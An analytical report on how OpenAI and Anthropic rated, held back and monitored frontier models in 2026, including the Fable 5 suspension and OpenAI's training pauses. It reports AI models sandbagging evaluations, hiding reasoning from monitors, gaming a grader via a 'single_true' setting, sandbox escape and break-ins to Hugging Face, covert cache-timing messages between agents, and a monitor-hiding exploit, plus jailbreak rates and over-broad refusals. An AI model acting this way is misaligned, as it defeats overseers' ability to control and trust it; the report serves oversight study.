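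Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show what it is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. When OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it didn't hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice test. But in another experiment, the same kind of warning alone made Astra write down less of its reasoning while attacking a decoy target, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. OpenAI has since recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that block a model from proceeding, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

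Weak elicitation and sandbagging can only make a model look less capable than it is. They therefore cast little doubt on Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a working attack on a hardened browser is good evidence however the model behaved in other tests. OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement are less secure, because a model that can underperform without detection may be more capable than its test results suggest.

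Benchmarks also become less useful once every new model scores near the top, because they can't distinguish a model that has just reached High from one that is close to Critical. For this reason, OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to identify High models in cybersecurity, and is thinking of retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above.

Other tests have faults. In an older test for Critical capability in biology, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate checkpoints worked out that only one was correct because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and is retiring that test too. Replacing tests is sensible, but each replacement needs a new threshold, and there is less experience to show whether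 it is set at the right level.

Another problem is that OpenAI assesses its own models. It chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, runs most of the evaluations and makes the decision. In 2023 it promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under version 2, it works with outside evaluators only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and "when available and feasible".

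Outsiders tested Astra before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to a version that did not refuse requests. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how well Astra could control its written reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. These checks are valuable, but OpenAI still made the decision.

OpenAI decided against its immediate commercial interest in Astra's case, which is some evidence of its honesty. But this is only one case, and the rating hurt the company less than it might have, because OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A borderline model that OpenAI had no safeguards for would be a better test.

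A developer can make up for some of these weaknesses by treating a model as over the threshold when it can't show that the model is under it. OpenAI did this when it rated Astra High in biology, noting that further laboratory studies might eventually show the rating to be unnecessary. Its statement of 7 August was similar. Poor evidence then leads to more protection instead of less, but some legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions.

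Precaution works only if something makes the developer suspicious, so it does little about a model that sandbags its evaluations without being noticed. The framework also doesn't define how much doubt justifies a precautionary rating.

### Perplexity as a trigger

The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity and base shared limits partly on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't test for particular skills.

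A language model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the negative of the average, over the whole text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* defines perplexity as the exponential of this number. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

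Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for a fixed sample of its own code, which OpenAI keeps out of its training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* lists several of these figures with the abilities OpenAI connects to each. The third column below converts each figure into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

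| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI connects to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
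| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Perplexity would be useful for a training rule because developers can measure it continually during pretraining with little compute. They wouldn't have to wait two weeks for a result while training continued, and they could stop before perplexity fell to a limit. A perplexity test is also harder to contaminate than a public benchmark if the developer keeps the test data private. OpenAI preferred perplexity for this reason when it trained GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

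Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different training and evaluation data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

The most serious weakness of a rule based on perplexity is probably that it misses gains from reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, and the rule would have missed almost all of that improvement. The figures then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of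 this curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently, and a developer can lower its model's perplexity just by changing its set of tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model, 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. That figure is close to the one for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might switch to bits per byte, which measures prediction error relative to the length of the raw text and so doesn't depend on the tokens.

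Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article also reports that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date. Even with a limit, nobody could have predicted from the score alone that a model at 0.76 would produce new mathematics, or which dangerous abilities it would also have.

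Perplexity therefore looks more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is Critical. A developer could run its full set of dangerous-capability tests each time log-perplexity fell by a fixed amount, much as OpenAI once planned to do with effective compute. During pretraining, perplexity would be a better trigger than effective compute because staff can measure it directly, whereas they have to estimate how much an improvement in method adds to effective compute. Reinforcement learning would still need a separate trigger.

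## Holding back a release

Once a developer rates a model High or Critical, it must decide who may use the model and for what. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly released such models to only some people, or to everyone with some abilities blocked, rather than releasing them without restrictions or withholding them entirely.

### From no release to full release

The table lists the main options, from the strictest to the loosest.

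| Option | Who can use the model | What enforces the limit | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Only the staff who test and secure it | Withheld release approval, encrypted weights | Nobody gets any benefit from the model yet |
| Internal use only | The developer's employees | Staff permissions and monitoring | Customers wait while the developer benefits |
| Trusted access | Vetted people and organisations | Account vetting and login security | Anyone not on the list goes without, including many defenders |
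| General release with the dangerous capability blocked | Anyone, for most purposes | Refusals and classifiers | The safeguards block or delay some harmless work |
| Full release | Anyone | Ordinary usage rules, or nothing if the developer publishes the weights | None |

Customers can't use a model that runs on the developer's own servers until the developer gives them access. Withholding approval is therefore a strong control, because it works regardless of users' skill, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company took to secure Astra. A thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't run it without the key. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption is much less help against an intruder who controls those servers.

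Account vetting is useful when the same request could be innocent or criminal. A security engineer and a thief may both ask a model to find the flaws in a program, and the developer can't tell them apart by the wording, so it checks who is asking. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists who need to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. The website Claw Times reported that from June 2026 OpenAI would require individual users of its most permissive cyber models to have logins that resist phishing, which makes it harder for a criminal to bypass the vetting by taking over an approved account.

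Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, and they also use classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's output as it appears. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and the system withholds the answer if that model finds a violation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from someone doing ordinary security work.

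### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Claw Times described the model as able to find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise scornful of the company's pauses, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

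On 9 June Anthropic began offering this class of model more widely, releasing two products built on one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set those classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually only get answers to requests within this margin, and so gains little. But the margin also makes the model refuse reasonable requests, and Anthropic made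 it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone.

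On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his explanation that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

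The government relied on export control law, which mostly deals with sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

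The legal basis looks weak in places. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible and, according to Gizmodo, did not mention cybersecurity. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and said the technical facts behind it were contested.

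The government has explained its reasons only in general terms. Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes the order harder to understand.

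Anthropic also argued that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. A suspension of a few days was defensible because it takes time to find out what a bypass allows, but 18 days without published reasons is harder to defend.

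### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not order it to. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy (Raj, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for about 20 organisations (DeepLearning.AI, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

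Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's announcement mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only notified the government. But *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) quotes a memo, via another news outlet, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which would amount to a veto over each one.

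The request had no clear legal force. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release, but the framework for those reviews didn't exist yet. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. Still, the company had good reason to cooperate. Gold's source said the administration considered Sol "on par" with Mythos, and Commerce had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier.

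OpenAI's own Critical rule did not apply to Sol. The company rated the model below Critical because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

### Astra's two levels of access

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it gave ordinary customers a version that blocks advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The hacking results that OpenAI published with the Critical rating reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what ordinary customers can do with it if the safeguards hold.

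OpenAI's main published evidence on that point is a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals was therefore 8.5% for Astra, almost four fifths lower than Sol's 41%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For Sol, the equivalent figure would be over 99%.

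Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and account monitoring back up the refusals. A user who tries ten jailbreaks in a row may be noticed, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The calculation is therefore a better measure of the refusals than of the whole system. OpenAI also wrote the tests itself, and a different set of jailbreaks could give a very different percentage.

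OpenAI had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user directing it. It gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI still added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power.

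OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities. This harms security because attackers with other tools don't have to wait for Daybreak Blue.

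### Models that stayed unreleased

OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and reports that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Unauthorised behaviour is difficult to handle with a partial release. Account vetting and refusals deal with users who ask for harmful things, but a model can overstep its instructions while doing an ordinary task for a trustworthy customer. This may be why OpenAI held back the whole model instead of blocking one capability.

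In November, Anthropic held back new models until its misuse classifiers could be improved. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Several news reports conflated this with another decision that Amodei announced in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The National, for example, reported that Anthropic was postponing the release of its next model, and then explained the delay to its training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The release hold and the training delay apply to different models and end on different conditions, so Anthropic could lift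 one and keep the other.

It is also unclear which models the release hold covers. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it applies to some of Anthropic's frontier models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay. Either the hold began after that or it didn't include them. Customers could not have known about the hold from Anthropic's list of products.

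### Published weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because the company or its cloud partners controlled the servers the model ran on. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because people download the files and run them on their own machines, and taking down the original files does not remove those copies.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards, just as theft does, so the middle rows of the table don't apply to an open-weight model. The developer can't publish the weights only for biology students, or add a better classifier when someone finds a bypass.

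A developer can hold back an open-weight model only before release. In deciding whether to release it, the developer has to assume that users will remove every safeguard, and therefore needs tests like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss-120b.

The law may not help much after publication either. US export rules make an exception for software already widely disseminated, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that even Anthropic could plausibly have claimed it for Fable 5. The argument would presumably be stronger for a model anyone can download, so a government that wants to stop an open-weight release should probably act before it happens.

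### How a release hold fails

Users may find ways round a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them, so it tries to ensure that the ones people find are minor. A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of answer out of the model, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and can give whoever has it something close to full access to a restricted model. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

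When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw the model, and the industry has no agreed way to make that decision. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A common scale would not have bound the Commerce Department, but it would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about.

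Stealing a model's weights is worse than jailbreaking it, because the thief can use the model as freely as someone who downloaded an open-weight one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers and also calls for protection against insiders. Business Today reported that Anthropic had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

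A hold can also miss a version of a model that has a different name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a rule that named only Mythos would have left Fable available. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check the aliases, routing and fallback settings in their software as well as the model names, because these settings could send a request to a restricted model without the user choosing it.

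Small changes to the weights raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer has to hold back a model, trains it for another week and gives it a new version number. If the rule applies only to a named product, the developer can release the new version. If every change requires a full new assessment, the developer can't easily release even a safety fix. A workable rule would cover a model and everything trained from it, unless the developer shows that a new version is less dangerous. The rule also needs to specify the model's safeguards, since weights that are acceptable behind classifiers can be unacceptable without them.

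### The internal-deployment gap

A release restriction leaves the developer free to use the model internally. During a hold, thousands of its employees could in principle have the model write code, run experiments and operate company systems. The developer would keep much of the model's economic value, so a hold costs it less than it appears to. The risks of theft and unauthorised action would also remain.

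Both companies have put some limits on internal use. OpenAI says that models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and that it monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. These controls are useful, and the evidence suggests that they are needed. When OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model still received flags for serious misaligned behaviour, though about half as many as Sol.

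The Commerce Department's order was an unusual case of a government restricting a model's use within the company that developed it, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But the order restricted use by nationality, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to connect to the company's systems, and American employees could have continued using the model. Amodei now wants a law requiring risk assessments for models that the large developers use internally, according to Scripps News.

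### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can see whether a model is available. Customers knew on 12 June that Fable 5 was no longer available, and on 1 July that it was available again. They can also see some of what a partial release blocks, because Anthropic notifies users when a classifier stops a request to Fable 5 and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. A researcher could send the same set of harmless security questions every week and measure how often the model refuses them.

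Outsiders have a much harder time detecting a hold on a model that was never available. A developer may have kept it back for safety, or because it was unfinished or too expensive to run, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. The public learned how long Anthropic had held back Mythos when Amodei wrote about it in a post months later.

Outsiders can only partly check how strong safeguards are. They can show that a weakness exists by finding a jailbreak, but a failed search shows much less, since someone with more time or skill might succeed. They also can't reproduce OpenAI's 91.5% without its test requests, or see how many accounts its monitoring has flagged.

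Outsiders can't observe internal use unless the developer lets them in. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded assessors, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these assessors are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

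## Holding back training

A developer can keep making a model more capable while withholding it from the public. A training restriction is meant to prevent this, but "training" covers many kinds of jobs, and a company can stop one kind while continuing the others.

### What "stop training" could mean

Pretraining and RL both change a model's weights, so almost everyone would count them as training. Other work is harder to classify. Researchers run small experiments to decide which methods to use in a large run, and they evaluate checkpoints during training. They also do a lot of inference, which means running a model without changing its weights. In research clusters, the servers that a company reserves for its own experiments, inference often involves tools that let the model write and execute code. A finished model can write problems and worked solutions for training its successor, or help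 staff with AI research by writing training code and designing experiments.

| What the company agrees to stop | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining new models | Improve its existing models through RL |
| RL on models it plans to release | Pretrain new models, and run RL on models it wants only for research |
| Training runs above a set size | Run many small experiments and save the lessons for a large run later |
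| Every change to a model's weights | Evaluate existing checkpoints, give them tools, and have them write training data |
| Tool-using inference in research clusters | Pretrain new models, which needs no tools |
| Using the model to write training data for a successor | Train the model itself further, and train the successor on other data |
| Using the model for AI research | Train the model itself further, and give the research to an older model |

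The promise in the first row is weaker than it sounds. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining, so a halt on pretraining alone would not have prevented it.

The right definition of training depends on the danger the restriction is meant to prevent. A company worried that thieves will steal a more dangerous model than the current checkpoint should stop changing the weights. If the worry is that a model will break out of its sandbox, the company should stop running it with tools, whether or not its weights are changing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an evaluation, so a ban on changing weights would not have stopped the attack.

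A training restriction that names only one Critical model would miss the training data that model produces for others. Suppose a company freezes a Critical model but lets it write a million worked solutions for the next one. The frozen model becomes no more dangerous, but its successor picks up many of the same abilities.

Companies increasingly talk about "pacing" instead of stopping. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. By that definition, a company could pace its work by slowing down without stopping. OpenAI presented its two-week training pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That pause wouldn't count if engineers later made up the lost time.

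### Carrying out a hold inside the company

Staff first need a list of running jobs. For each job, the list would have to record the starting checkpoint, whether the job changes the weights, which tools and networks it can reach, and who is responsible for it. Without this, nobody can tell which jobs a hold covers. The job-by-job review that OpenAI had to do after the July incident gives some idea of how slow a hold can be without a good list.

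A list goes out of date when someone submits a new job, so the company also needs a check before each job starts. Large clusters have a scheduler, a program that controls which jobs get which chips and when. A company could set the scheduler to reject any job that loads a restricted checkpoint unless someone with authority has approved it. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages are coarser and don't settle whether a researcher may start another RL experiment during the research stage.

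Restricted checkpoints need to be frozen, so that staff keep the files but can't train from them. Encryption helps with this as well as with preventing theft, because whoever controls the key can decide which jobs may read the weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack. Deleting them would have been more thorough, but investigators may need to rerun a model to find out why it misbehaved.

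In 2026 OpenAI relied most on isolation. It often paused a job until staff had moved it to an environment that met a higher security standard. Under the August rules, any code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, and a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

That second requirement was hard to meet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after July the company kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. When it later had its own agents attack the environment, they gained some internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models practise on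 an "offline world" of stored web pages instead. The attack tests also showed that agents could pass messages between supposedly separate tasks by timing a processor's cache responses, so even a sealed cluster needs internal monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which read the model's reasoning and the full record of its actions. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

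This is a sensible default because a team that is still unsure has to stop the job. But it is less strict than an automatic stop, and some of the researchers who get the alert may want the run to continue.

A model could also evade the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

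### The cost of monitoring and the time to a stop

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. If a company runs tool-using research jobs on 10,000 chips, monitoring would need the equivalent of another 2,000 chips, or 48,000 chip-hours a day. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $96,000 a day, or about $35 million a year.

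If the company can't get more chips, research and monitoring have to share the 10,000 it has. About 8,333 go to research and 1,667 to monitoring, so the researchers lose a sixth of their computing power.

With the extra chips, 70 days of monitoring takes as much computing as the company would lose by leaving all 10,000 chips idle for two weeks. A pause therefore seems to waste fairly little computing, and would waste less if the company gave the idle chips other work. But a pause also delays the next model, and a company with close rivals may care much more about that delay than about the price of the computing.

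OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a fleet of agents could keep acting for an hour. In that time, 1,000 agents that each act once every 30 seconds would take 120,000 actions. Stopping the jobs with OpenAI's newer shutdown system takes at most another 35 seconds.

Both half-hours are targets, and they are counted from when the monitors notice something, so there is no limit if the monitors miss it. Still, an hour would be a big improvement on July, when agents had regained internet access by 8 July and the alert that led to the investigation came on 19 July. An hour would probably also have been soon enough to stop the agents from getting into Hugging Face, because in OpenAI's later replay the alert came more than 30 hours before they did, though faster agents would leave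 less time.

The company could avoid the second half-hour by having the system stop the job immediately and letting staff review it afterwards, which is closer to how OpenAI treats customers' tasks on Astra. If ten false alarms a day each left 1,000 chips idle for half an hour, the company would lose 5,000 chip-hours a day, about a tenth of what the monitors already use. The true number of false alarms could be much higher, and a stopped run may lose the work it has done since its last checkpoint. But if ten a day is roughly right, halving the agents' time seems well worth the loss.

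### OpenAI's holds, July to October 2026

In July OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. They got out by exploiting flaws in a shared service for installing software, where they also left each other messages. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. It attributes most of the trouble to an internal research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents earlier, because one of its teams saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the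 leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online.

The table lists the holds that followed, based on posts by OpenAI and the account of the September pause in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

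| When | What OpenAI stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Research jobs without those abilities, and products for customers |
| Two weeks after the incident, exact dates not given | RL on the latest models it planned to release | Pretraining and RL on research-only models, which the announcement did not mention |
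| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| From 7 August, job by job | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra work that did meet them |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | Products for customers and, apparently, security tests using frontier models |

The first hold addressed the danger most directly because it covered models that could act, whether or not they were in training. OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining jobs.

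OpenAI described the two-week pause as covering models "intended for deployment", but the model behind the July attack was never going to be deployed. Quarantining that model's weights dealt with the immediate problem. However, the pause as described would not have covered another research-only model with the same behavior. OpenAI's later report says more broadly that it delayed its frontier RL runs, so the pause may have covered more than the announcement suggested.

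OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. Making an exception for the smaller runs was reasonable, because a company can't learn whether a new sandbox will contain a model in training without putting some model in it, and a small run carries less risk. The company can also learn from the small runs how to make the large one more productive, so a hold of this kind may delay its progress by less than the length of the hold.

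OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The safeguards had come first, which is the right order, but the designation itself does not seem to have halted any large run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, as they had been since before the designation.

OpenAI also never seems to have stopped all work on Astra. On 18 August, some of its training and evaluations already met the new standard and continued, while a "significant number" of other jobs waited for staff to move them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up both companies' measures as "neither is stopping". That is fair for OpenAI as a whole, but it understates the holds on particular jobs, which OpenAI said had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

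The September pause, which began after a model in training reached an outside chatbot in the DNS breach, was wider. A Press Trust of India report that month quoted OpenAI as pausing all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the company stopped all training of those models, including pretraining. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could continue, because it doesn't involve tools. When OpenAI announced the end of the pause, the only work it mentioned resuming was RL training and internal inference, which fits the second reading a little better.

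OpenAI probably made another exception. It used its strongest models to attack its training environment and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed, so at least some of those tests must have taken place during the pause. The company would then have been running frontier models with tools, on hacking tasks, during a halt on exactly that kind of tool use. It is hard to see how else it could have tested the new defences against such capable attackers, but the exception carried much the same risk as the work it had stopped.

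The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had made the fixes and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The company announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that training had resumed. OpenAI is still banning live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget notes that it did not describe those improvements. It is a separate problem how a company should decide that it has done enough, including through the safety cases OpenAI has started to use.

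### Anthropic's pauses and delays

In August, when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

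An RL environment is a practice setting with tasks, tools and a grader, and one training run may use many of them. Pausing only the risky environments is a narrower measure than pausing the whole run, because the model can keep learning from the others. It may keep improving at mathematics, for example, while the company repairs the environments where it practises hacking. This works only if staff can tell in advance which environments are risky. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in ordinary training runs, by leaving notes in a service for installing software, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have listed the environments in those runs as dangerous.

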